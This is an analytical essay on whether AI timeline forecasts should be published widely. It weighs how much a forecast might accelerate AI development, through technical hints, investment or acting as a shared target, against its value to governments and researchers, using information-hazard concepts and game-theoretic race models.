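# Whether to publish AI timeline forecasts widely: the risk of speeding up AI against the value of public understanding

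## What is an AI timeline analysis, and why would anyone keep one private?

An AI timeline analysis is a reasoned estimate of when AI will reach a given level of ability, along with the data, model and argument behind it. The level is most often transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many of the people who produce these estimates think advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and they want governments and researchers to know how long they have to prepare. Some of them also fear that a widely read forecast will bring more money, talent and rivalry into AI development, and so bring the date closer. This tendency of a forecast to change what it forecasts is called reflexivity, and it is why people disagree about how much of a forecast to share and with whom.

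Forecasters arrive at their dates in several ways. Some survey AI researchers, and some collect predictions on platforms where people bet or compete for accuracy. Others estimate how much computing power a transformative system would need and when somebody could afford it, as Ajeya Cotra did in a 2020 draft, or extend a trend in what existing systems can do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They found that surveys, prediction markets and computing-power models had all moved towards earlier dates over about five years, and that much of the apparent disagreement comes from people forecasting different events. In a 2023 survey, for instance, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation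 of labour. Even for a single definition, the framing of a survey question can shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

By November 2026, the shortest serious forecasts looked about a year ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, meaning that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) puts the chance of that in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Such forecasts now reach beyond specialists. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported the shortened dates in Defense One, a defence news outlet.

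### What a timeline analysis contains

A full analysis can hold four kinds of content:

- a date or, better, a probability distribution, which spreads the forecaster's belief over many possible years;
- outside-view reasons, which rest on trends, base rates and comparisons and need no technical detail;
- inside-view reasons, which rest on how the technology works, such as which methods will combine well;
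- non-public evidence from inside AI companies, such as test scores for models they have not released.

An invented example shows how the effects of publishing these differ. A forecaster writes a memo giving even odds of transformative AI within four years. Her outside-view reason is that the length of the software jobs AI agents can finish has doubled every eight months. At that rate, six more doublings in four years would take them from one-day jobs to jobs of about three months. Her inside-view reason concerns two published techniques, one for long-term memory and one for checking a model's own work. Each has disappointed alone, but she thinks the checking technique would catch the errors that the memory technique introduces. Finally, an engineer at an AI company told her over dinner that the company tried the combination in the spring and halved its training costs.

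A rival developer who reads only the date learns nothing about how to build anything, though an investor might still act on it. The developer learns little more from the doubling trend, since the data are already public, but a critic can check the trend and perhaps reject it. The passage about the two techniques is a research proposal that anyone with the staff and computers can take up. The engineer's remark removes most of the risk from that proposal, because the developer knows that the experiment works before paying for it. The developer also learns from the remark roughly how far ahead the other company is.

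Real analyses combine these kinds of content. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, drew on trend extrapolation and expert feedback, as well as experience at OpenAI. It also shows how much a single date leaves out. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year, while their medians, the years by which they gave even odds, fell somewhat later.

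Non-public evidence has become much more important as research has moved inside the companies. In autumn 2026 METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined how fast the AI company Anthropic was improving its systems. According to METR's account, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also by Mowshowitz, the investigators saw internal benchmark scores, figures on training compute, staff surveys and records of what the company spent on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that it did so because the material was commercially sensitive and publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown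 Calls* (2026). Any company would give the first reason, but the second is particular to people who think that faster progress is itself dangerous.

### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for this worry comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper lists more than two dozen kinds. Most have nothing to do with forecasting, but a few fit this worry quite closely.

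An idea hazard is a general idea that is enough to create a risk, even without detailed specifications. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, since a well-prepared developer can work out the rest. He adds that merely showing something is possible can encourage others to replicate it. In the invented memo, pairing the two techniques is the hazardous idea, and the engineer's remark is the demonstration that it is possible.

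An attention hazard can arise even when every fact is already public. Someone looking for a powerful technology has many places to search, and a document that points to the most promising one shortens the search. Bostrom would say that drawing attention to known facts has effects of its own, so the concern applies even to forecasts built entirely from outside-view reasons, which their defenders say reveal nothing new. It is unclear how large those effects are for AI, which already gets plenty of attention in 2026.

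A forecast can also reveal something about the forecaster. Bostrom uses the term "signaling hazard" for the risk created when people's words or actions expose some hidden quality of theirs. If senior staff at an AI company start saying "two years" where they used to say "ten", rivals may infer that the company has seen something they haven't, whatever reasons the staff give. If a competitor gains strength from what it learns, Bostrom calls that a competitiveness hazard. Keeping a forecast private can also reveal information, because an adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude, as Bostrom points out, that the idea is valuable.

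All of this could apply to a trade secret in any industry. The AI debate differs because it also involves what he calls a development hazard, in which progress in a field produces harmful capabilities regardless of which competitor gets them. Someone who fears that any developer might lose control of a very powerful system has reason to worry about a forecast that speeds up all developers equally. Conjecture, an AI safety company, built its internal secrecy policy around this type alone, focusing on infohazards that accelerate the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of work.

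People usually describe the worry about acceleration as a worry about information hazards, but that concept is too narrow. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, and a forecast can draw in investors even if it is wrong. An overconfident prediction that AI will arrive next year might bring more money into the field than a sober one.

Bostrom's paper does not argue for secrecy either. He declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are, and says that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information are so large. He notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that secrecy encourages corruption. He adds that when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to provide more information. A date alone is arguably partial information of this kind. A venture capitalist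 who hears "2027" without the accompanying argument about loss of control has heard the part of the message most likely to speed up AI development.

### The terms of the trade

The harm from publishing an AI forecast can be measured in days of acceleration. Acceleration is how much sooner an action causes AI to reach a given capability, where capabilities are what AI systems can do, as distinct from how safe or controllable they are. Suppose publishing an analysis brings transformative AI forward by *n* days, and each lost day raises the probability of catastrophe by *r*. Publication then lowers the overall risk only if its benefits reduce that probability by more than *n* × *r*.

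The benefits can't be measured in a unit like that. Governments and researchers can time their preparations better if they know roughly when to expect a technology. Critics can find mistakes in a published analysis, which protects people who would otherwise rely on a wrong forecast. Publication can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows a fact and knows that the others know it, which lets them act on it together. For example, if a company is willing to slow down provided its rivals do too, a warning helps little when only that company has read it.

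In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he believes sharing evidence about what current models can do significantly improves society's ability to handle the risks. He acknowledged that this view was controversial among effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement that has produced much of the work on AI risk. Sarma and colleagues make a more modest case that AI forecasts can serve as scenarios to plan for, just as defence planners prepare for an invasion of Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

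Others doubt that the benefits are large. The April 2025 essay *Enough about AI timelines* argues that a person who changes strategy every time a new model shortens the forecasts probably has a fragile strategy, and should look for one that works across the whole range of dates. If that is right, most readers gain little from another timeline analysis, and even a small acceleration of AI development could outweigh the gain. But the argument suits individuals choosing projects better than it suits governments, because a legislature that expects transformative AI in 2060 has no reason to pass emergency powers this year.

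*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses a related objection to its own case for early preparation, which is that nearly every problem superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would bring may be able to wait until it exists. An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that pursues the goals its makers intended, could help solve the other problems, which would hardly matter if it were misaligned. On that view, only alignment work is urgent. Warning the general public would then have less benefit, but warning safety researchers would be about as valuable as before.

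### Whether earlier is worse

We have not yet defended the quantity *r*. Speeding up AI is harmful only if its earlier arrival leaves less time for safety work, and if that time would do some good. One could also think that delay is more dangerous.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that alignment would take about 50 years to solve at a steady pace. Each year of research would then remove about one percentage point of risk. At that rate, accelerating AI by a day adds roughly a 1 in 36,500 chance of catastrophe, and accelerating it by a week adds about 1 in 5,200. These probabilities are small, but they matter because the harm would be so great.

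McAleese weighed this against the dangers of waiting by distinguishing state risks from step risks. State risks, such as asteroid strikes and nuclear war, build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable to them. Step risks come with a particular transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. An aligned superintelligence could end many state risks, so each year of delay prolongs exposure to them. Using figures from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which puts existential catastrophe from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century and from all natural causes at 1 in 10,000, McAleese estimated the risk from this exposure at roughly 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the benefit of a year of alignment research.

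The better argument for speed is that an aligned superintelligence could help humanity manage the risks from other new technologies. If humanity must face all these transitions anyway, it might do better to face AI first. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 this century. McAleese added other technologies, including unforeseen ones, and reached a total of about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. He concluded that hastening AI would make sense if each further year without it added more than about one percentage point of risk from other sources. Spread evenly over a century, 8% comes to less than a tenth of a point a year, which favours delay. The risks from these transitions do not arrive evenly, however, and the yearly risk might be much higher in a decade when small groups could build pandemic pathogens.

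Delay can also create an overhang, a gap between what could already be built with existing resources and what has been built. If computing hardware keeps getting cheaper while AI development is delayed, more groups will be able to afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no money for a safety team. McAleese thought this was undesirable, though he preferred to address it by slowing hardware progress rather than by speeding up AI.

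His estimate of one point a year carries most of the weight here, and he called it very uncertain himself. It also treats every year alike, although he expected alignment research to become more relevant as the decisive systems drew near. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds that possibility into a model of safety knowledge, *S*:

growth of *S* = σ(*F*) × *y*(*s*) − *d* × (growth of *F*) × *S*

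Here *F* is the level of the most capable AI and *s* is the share of research effort that goes to safety. The first term makes the productivity of safety work depend on how capable the available models are. The second makes old knowledge lose value as the frontier advances. The paper uses the model to compare the benefits of pausing early or late, for a pause of fixed length. Rising productivity favours waiting, and knowledge gained later has less time to become outdated, but hazards go unaddressed in the meantime, which favours pausing sooner.

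The same reasoning applies to time lost. If strong models are good research assistants, a forecast that shortens the years of weak models prevents less safety research than one that shortens the last months before superintelligence. A day of acceleration in 2021 and a day in late 2026 may therefore do quite different amounts of harm, even if the forecasts that caused them are almost identical.

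## How could a published forecast speed up AI development?

A forecast speeds up AI development only if it changes what someone does. A developer might take a technical idea from the forecaster's argument. Readers who believe the date might invest in AI companies or go to work for them. Companies might also treat the forecast trend as a schedule and push to meet it. Sarma and colleagues discuss the effects on investment and schedules as examples of reflexivity. They think optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. They don't estimate how large these effects are, so one can only break each chain of events into steps and judge how likely each step is.

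### Technical hints

Someone who argues that AI will arrive soon usually has to explain how, and the explanation may be useful to a developer. Several things have to be true before it speeds anything up:

- The argument names a method, or a combination of methods, precisely enough for someone to try it.
- Someone with enough staff and computing power reads it and takes it seriously.
- That developer would not have tried the same thing soon anyway.
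- The method works, and it removes an obstacle that was actually holding the developer back.

If a published forecast hints at an idea that a developer would have had six months later anyway, the hint can save at most six months, and only on that piece of work.

The closest real example is *Are we in an AI overhang?*, which Andy Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, posted on the forum LessWrong in July 2020. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and Jones feared that companies could already build something far more powerful but hadn't realised it. He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and as much again on capital investment. He therefore found a project 100 times larger, costing a billion dollars or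 more, entirely plausible, and he expected GPT-3 to trigger such projects at Google and Facebook within months.

Jones then went through the obstacles and suggested ways around them. GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, because the computation its design required rose with the square of the length, but Jones thought there were many plausible fixes. Developers might also have to network half a million chips instead of 500. He considered this a potentially serious problem, but thought they could design algorithms around it. A model 1,000 times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, and he noted that the world's 130 million books alone contain more words than that.

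An engineer at Google would have learned very little from this list. Some commenters were more specific. One suggested that Big Bird, a method in which a model attends to only parts of a long text, could reduce the computation that long texts require. Another cited a comparison in which XLNet, a model more than a year old, did about as well with 0.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) as GPT-3 did with 5 billion. Researchers had already published both methods, so the comments created at most what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The simplest idea was the most useful to a competitor, namely that it could afford to build the same kind of model a hundred times larger and would probably profit from doing so.

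Outside forecasters are less likely to give the leading companies a useful hint in 2026, because so much of the research now happens inside those companies, but a developer that is further behind could still learn something from a published forecast.

### Money and talent

A forecast might also speed up AI development by persuading people to invest. For that to happen, an investor has to believe the date, see it mainly as a chance to make money, and be able to get money to a developer whose work affects the pace of AI. The developer then has to use the money to get more computing power or do more research than it otherwise would have.

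In April 2025, a commenter called titotal wrote under *Enough about AI timelines* that they could not understand why people worried about AI safety were trying to convince the public that timelines were short. Titotal thought an investor who believed this but did not care about existential risk would "rush to invest briefcases full of cash into the AI race", making timelines shorter and more dangerous.

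Ben West replied that he was the corresponding author on a forecasting paper and had worried about the same thing before publication, but did not feel that his fears had come true. He didn't name the paper, but it was almost certainly *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which West, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR had published the month before. Sarma and colleagues cite its finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can finish on their own had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

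West gave several reasons. In his experience, very few people sincerely believe in short timelines without being scared by them. Investors who say they believe usually mean that they expect AI companies to multiply their revenue a hundredfold in five years, not to become capable of imposing a global totalitarian state. Venture capitalists who expect that growth tend to fund startups that build products on existing language models, because almost all venture capitalists manage too little money to invest in the big labs. An investor as large as Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, probably has better information than West could publish. West conceded that anyone can buy publicly traded shares, but he had noticed no jump in the share price of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, when the paper came out.

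These points are reasonable, but most of them rest on the people West happens to have met, and he acknowledged that those who contact him are probably not a representative sample. A fund manager who read the paper and bought shares would have had no reason to write to METR. West also allowed that funding startups might shorten timelines in some way, but startups matter more than his argument suggests. They pay the big labs for access to models, so venture money can reach the leading developers as sales. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), rapid growth in revenue and funding lets Anthropic and OpenAI secure a larger share of the world's computing power.

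The share price is a weak test. Nvidia is so large, and its price moves so much for other reasons, that nobody could see the effect of a paper that persuaded investors to put in an extra billion dollars. The price can also react late. In January 2025 the company suddenly lost about $600 billion in value. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, many investors blamed the low training cost of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But DeepSeek had published that figure on 26 December, about a month earlier. Anyone watching the share price for only a few days after that would have concluded that the figure didn't matter.

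The same episode suggests that written analysis can sometimes move a great deal of money. MarketWatch attributed the fall partly to a blogger who had argued that Nvidia's customers might not keep spending so heavily. That analysis drove money away from AI, but a persuasive forecast could presumably attract it.

West couldn't have learned much about acceleration from a jump in the price either. When someone buys existing Nvidia shares, the money goes to the seller, and Nvidia makes no extra chips as a direct result. In April 2025 the leading AI labs were either private companies or parts of much larger ones, so no share price tracked investment in them alone. The lack of a jump is some evidence against a very large and immediate reaction, which is roughly what titotal had in mind, but we can learn almost nothing from it about a smaller or slower one.

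Some critics of the AI industry would reject West's claim that people who accept short timelines also come to care about the risk. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty about AGI helps attract investment. Because the date is vague, promoters can call AGI both inevitable and unpredictable, and the tension between utopian and apocalyptic stories helps sustain funding. On this account, a frightening forecast promotes AI almost as well as a hopeful one. But the argument is about general expectations of AGI, so it is hard to say how much any single forecast adds.

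Talent has received less attention than money, although a persuaded researcher can join a leading lab much more easily than a persuaded venture capitalist can buy a meaningful share of one. It also matters what kind of work persuaded people choose. Nine months after his post, Jones wrote that GPT-3 had led him to drop everything and move into AI safety. He knew nobody else who had done so, even in circles where he would have expected it.

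Finally, extra money may not buy extra computing power. Epoch AI reported that by May 2026 the supply of AI computing was tight and the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% that year. When chips are scarce, a new investor's money partly bids up the price and takes chips away from someone else. Higher prices encourage suppliers to expand, but slowly. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), so money that a forecast attracts today might have much of its effect in late 2028. Someone with a one-year timeline should therefore worry less about forecasts attracting investment than someone with a ten-year timeline.

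### Forecasts as targets

Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped bring itself about. Gordon Moore, who co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he later predicted a doubling every two years. Sarma and colleagues describe how the observation became a shared roadmap. The Semiconductor Industry Association used it as the baseline for its technology plans, which let companies, investors and governments coordinate research and investment years ahead.

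A forecast can speed up development in this way only if it states a definite pace that is faster than the industry would have managed without it. Companies also have to believe that their competitors will keep to that pace, and that falling behind will be worse for them than keeping up. Suppliers have to plan around the same pace.

In a 1997 Scientific American interview, *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore said that people knew they had to stay on the curve to remain competitive, so they put in the effort. He also called Moore's law the best thing he ever did for the Japanese semiconductor industry. Memory chips had gone from one megabit to 4, 16 and 64, and once Japanese companies understood the pattern, they "could multiply by four as well as any of us". They could see from the trend what to aim for next and worked out the engineering themselves, without learning any technical secrets from it.

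Moore himself helped to spread the law, though. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Intel and its predecessor Fairchild, argues that Moore designed it to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and manufacturing equipment, so Moore and his closest associates promoted the law heavily and helped to set up the industry's roadmaps. An outside forecaster who publishes a graph has far less influence over suppliers.

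Mollick (2006) describes how predictions from Moore's law became production goals, and how meeting those goals then seemed to confirm the law, but finds that the law's actual performance doesn't justify the glowing claims about it. Part of the problem is that Moore himself changed the doubling period from one year to two. If people revise a forecast to fit the industry, a close match between the two doesn't prove that the industry was following the forecast. Nobody knows how quickly chips would have improved without the law.

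Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, notes that AI has no single agreed pace for efficiency gains, although recent trends have matched or exceeded the pace of Moore's law. The doubling of task lengths that West and his colleagues measured could serve as a target because it is simple and widely known. But there seems to be no public example yet of an AI company adopting an outside forecast as its schedule, and fear of a particular rival may push a company harder than any trend does.

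Companies also have their own plans. OpenAI went from 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the company internally expects to reach the low double digits in 2027. Outside forecasters mostly extrapolate from what companies like OpenAI are already doing, so the companies learn little from their forecasts.

A forecast that serves as a shared target would matter more if growth in AI computing power were about to slow. Epoch AI expects that the top labs may use up most of the world's spare AI computing power within a few years. After that, quadrupling their computing power each year would require total capital spending to more than double annually, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Chipmakers, power companies and lenders would all have to commit money assuming that the others were doing the same. A widely accepted forecast of rapid progress could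 help them do so, much as Moore's law did for Intel's suppliers.

### How many days would it take off?

A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose the computing power used to train the most advanced models grows by a factor of *k* each year, and a forecast permanently raises its level by a fraction *x*. Developers then reach every future level of training compute earlier by

*time saved* = ln(1 + *x*) / ln(*k*) years.

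With fourfold annual growth, a lasting 1% rise puts developers ln(1.01) / ln(4) = 0.0072 years, or about 2.6 days, ahead of the old trend. This is the time the old trend would have taken to grow by 1%.

Fourfold growth is a little below Epoch AI's November 2026 central estimate of five times a year since 2020 (90% range of four to six). Using the fivefold rate reduces the answer to about 2.3 days. Since 2010, growth has averaged 4.4 times a year, and Epoch AI attributes most of it to increased spending, which is the part that investors can affect. The recent figures are less certain than they look, because outsiders have had little data on the training of closed models since early 2025.

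Growth might slow as the labs run out of spare capacity to take over. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing by only 2.5 times a year. The performance a dollar buys is growing by 1.49 times a year, which is roughly how fast purchases of computing power would grow if spending stayed flat.

| Yearly growth in computing power | What it corresponds to | Days saved by a lasting 1% rise |
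|---|---|---|
| 6 times | Top of the range for training compute | 2.0 |
| 5 times | Central estimate for training compute | 2.3 |
| 4 times | Bottom of the range | 2.6 |
| 2.5 times | AI chips sold each quarter | 4.0 |
| 1.49 times | Flat spending on improving chips | 9.1 |

The same 1% saves more time when growth is slow, because the trend takes longer to supply it.

In 2020, one wealthy reader could have made a noticeable difference to a leading AI project, but hardly any could now. By Jones's estimate, 1% of the computing cost of GPT-3 was $50,000. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and 1% of that is $500 million. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so raising it by 1% would take nearly $10 billion of extra spending every year.

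Even so, 2.3 days is not obviously negligible. At the daily rate McAleese guessed, it would add about a 1 in 16,000 chance of catastrophe.

The calculation leaves out a good deal, and the omissions don't all point the same way:

- It assumes a single step up in the level of compute. If a forecast instead raised the yearly growth factor by 1%, from 5 to 5.05, the gap would widen every year, and developers would reach a level that had been five years away about 11 days early.
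- It covers only computing power. A technical hint, or a talented researcher who changes jobs, could speed up progress without adding any chips.
- It treats money and computing power as interchangeable, although shortages and construction delays make the real effect of extra money smaller and later.
- It assumes that the rise lasts. If AI disappoints investors who had expected it in 2027, they may leave, and spending could fall below where it would have been without the forecast.
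- It assumes that computing power determines the date. If data or new ideas are the real obstacle, reaching a given level of compute 2.3 days early might bring transformative AI forward by much less.

The 1% is also invented. No published evidence supports that figure for any forecast, and the true number could easily be 0.01%, which would make the time saved about half an hour.

### Would it have happened anyway?

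All of these estimates depend on what developers and investors would have done without the forecast. A LessWrong moderator considered this question when promoting *Are we in an AI overhang?* to more of the site's readers. The moderator had worried that spreading the idea of an overhang might be something like an information hazard, since AI companies could respond by scaling up without concern for safety. After talking to others, the moderator decided that the post added little risk.

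When Jones asked why, the moderator answered that the view was already fairly common among machine learning researchers, so making it slightly less common wouldn't achieve much, whereas a good write-up could create common knowledge and help people coordinate. The post also emphasized safety more than its likely replacement would. It had already attracted plenty of readers on the technology site Hacker News, and it also reached Slashdot. Promoting it within LessWrong would mainly add readers who already cared about safety.

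This is a good defence of the decision to promote the post, but a weaker defence of writing it. It is also in tension with a comment on the same page by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Gwern argued that OpenAI was betting on the scaling hypothesis, which its competitors didn't believe. The hypothesis holds that simple methods become very capable when developers scale them up enough. Gwern thought Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on this idea, and DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, with the brain as a model. In Gwern's view, both could easily have afforded to copy OpenAI but lacked "the courage of their convictions". If Gwern was right, the view was common among researchers but rare among the people who controlled the budgets, whom a persuasive post might have influenced.

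When someone planned to share the discussion on Hacker News, one reader was unsure that a comment in it should get much attention, calling it "essentially a persuasive essay" for other groups to compete with OpenAI. Jones replied that executives could easily wonder for themselves why a competitor had something they lacked. He thought OpenAI's own decision to let outside developers use GPT-3 was the stronger provocation. Another reader countered that having a thought is different from acting on it, citing carmakers, who could see for 15 years that electric cars were the future but were still very slow to switch.

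Later events mostly support the people who thought the post was harmless. Nine months later, nobody had announced a project using close to 100 times the computing power of GPT-3. Jones called his own post "shrill" and said that convincing the people with the money was much harder than he had thought, which he didn't mind. About two years after the post, Gwern reported that Google Brain and DeepMind had both moved a long way towards scaling, and attributed this to the continuing results after GPT-3. We can't rule out that the post changed a few minds at either company. But if a widely read essay with cost estimates failed to persuade executives when scaling was still contested, a new forecast probably has less effect now that they all accept scaling.

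In a separate forum discussion about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a few months before its stronger model GPT-4, people discussed whether an early burst of excitement makes any difference in the end. One participant argued that if a release brings the excitement forward by three months, transformative AI arrives at least three months sooner, because investment, talent and demand for chips all come earlier and compound, as does the help that AI gives to AI research.

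The other participant disagreed, arguing that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back but released GPT-4 on the day it actually came out, the companies already active would have had enough money to work at nearly full speed in the meantime. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive, with the same potential to earn revenue. Releases that excite investors were almost certain to happen at some point before transformative AI, so the participant found it hard to see how having them three months earlier could make transformative AI arrive more than three months earlier.

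That last argument is sound as long as early excitement only makes the same development happen sooner. If the whole path moves three months earlier, every milestone arrives exactly three months earlier, however fast progress is, so compounding alone can't add to the speedup. For a larger gain, the excitement would have to make progress faster than it would otherwise have been, for example by drawing in investors who would never have come later.

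Whether the shift reaches three months depends on what limits investment. If investors and new staff need time to organise after they first take notice, starting three months earlier saves the full three months. If investment follows what the models can do and how much they earn, the early start hardly matters, because GPT-4 would have attracted the same money when it came out. The sceptical participant guessed that the truth lay in between. He added that holding ChatGPT back would also have delayed policymakers' attention, and that regulation may depend more on elapsed time than research does.

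The same reasoning applies to forecasts, which are meant to get people's attention before the technology itself does. If investment follows capability and governments mainly need time, an early warning speeds up AI very little and gives governments a head start. In 2026 investors also have much better evidence than a forecast. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of the year. An investor who wasn't persuaded by that growth is unlikely to be persuaded by a nonprofit's forecast.

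## Does knowing who is ahead make an AI race more dangerous?

A forecast could make AI more dangerous without making it arrive sooner. A developer that learns a rival is just behind may skip safety work to stay ahead. The standard argument comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which uses a small mathematical model of a race to create the first powerful AI. In the model, the danger can rise when competitors know more about each other's abilities, or even about their own.

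### The race model

Each team in the race has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

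Suppose there are two teams, and both know that one of them is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then win, with a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

So the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* exceeds 1. If it took more precautions it would lose the race, and if it took fewer it would add to the risk of disaster for no benefit, since it is winning anyway.

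With a lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of *e* = 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The laggard would get just under 0.2 by overtaking and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by conceding, so it concedes. If the leader chose a safer 0.6, the laggard could overtake with a safety level of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.3 it would get by conceding. The leader's payoff would then fall from 0.4 to about 0.2.

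Both teams would prefer the leader to choose 0.6 and win, because the leader would get 0.6 and the laggard 0.3, both more than before. But the laggard has no way to promise that it won't overtake, so the leader can't risk choosing 0.6.

A smaller lead makes this worse. If Δ is 0.05, the chance of disaster is 90%, and if Δ is 0.5 or more, it is zero. Nobody can measure Δ or *e* for real companies, so these percentages show only the direction of the incentives.

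### How much the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compared three conditions, assuming that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. Giving up every precaution raises a team's score by only 1, so when µ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions.

- **No information.** Neither team knows any capability, including its own. With two teams, each has an even chance of winning. Giving up a little safety, ε, raises that chance by ε/µ, which is worth ε*se*/µ, and costs ε/2 in extra risk. These balance at *s* = µ/(2*e*), up to a maximum of 1.
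- **Own capability only.** Each team chooses *s* = *x*/(1 + *e*), again up to 1. Weak teams take the most risk, because they are unlikely to win otherwise.
- **Everyone's capability.** The leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, as above.

Averaging over all the capabilities that two teams might have, their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| Maximum capability, µ | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
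|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 87% | 80% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The teams are always safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability. That seemed fairly realistic in 2013, because organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was to build or which route would work. It is much less realistic in 2026, because a leading company has test scores for its own unreleased models and knows a good deal about its own capability. A publisher can therefore usually affect only whether the company learns about its rivals.

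In the original model, at this level of enmity, telling every team where the others stand makes the race safer if µ is below about 1.67 and more dangerous if it is higher. When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster requires a weak winner, so both teams must be weak. The chance of this falls with the square of µ as µ grows. When everyone's capability is known, the danger comes from close races, and the chance of a close race falls only in proportion to µ. At µ = 2, the two teams are within 0.5 of each other about 44% of the time, and the risk of disaster in those races averages just over half.

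The effect of sharing this information also depends on the enmity between the teams. When enmity is at its maximum (*e* = 1), sharing never makes a two-team race safer. Companies that would be content to see a competitor succeed therefore have more to gain from openness than governments that regard each other's success as a catastrophe.

### When luck matters

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced that assumption with a contest in which luck plays a part. If one state's score is higher by *k*, its chance of winning is

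1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's choice approaches Δ/*e*, the rule in the earlier model.

Revealing capabilities has two effects: states that learn they are far apart compete less hard, and states that learn they are close give up safety to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only in very decisive races. In the example they plotted, public information became the more dangerous condition when *m*, which measures decisiveness, rose above 6. In less decisive races, luck matters more, so a state that gives up safety gains little extra chance of winning, even against a close rival.

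They conclude that openness is safer early on, when nobody is sure which research will work, and that secrecy can be safer near the end or in a well-established field. It isn't obvious which of these situations AI is in as of 2026. If companies can reach transformative AI by spending more on methods that already work, the race is probably quite decisive. If they still need a new idea, a smaller company could find it first, and there is less reason to hide who is ahead.

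### When rivals can respond

In both of these models, competitors choose their safety levels only once. Real companies can watch each other for years and change course, so information can also help them coordinate. A company may be willing to slow down if its rival does, but only if it can find out whether the rival has.

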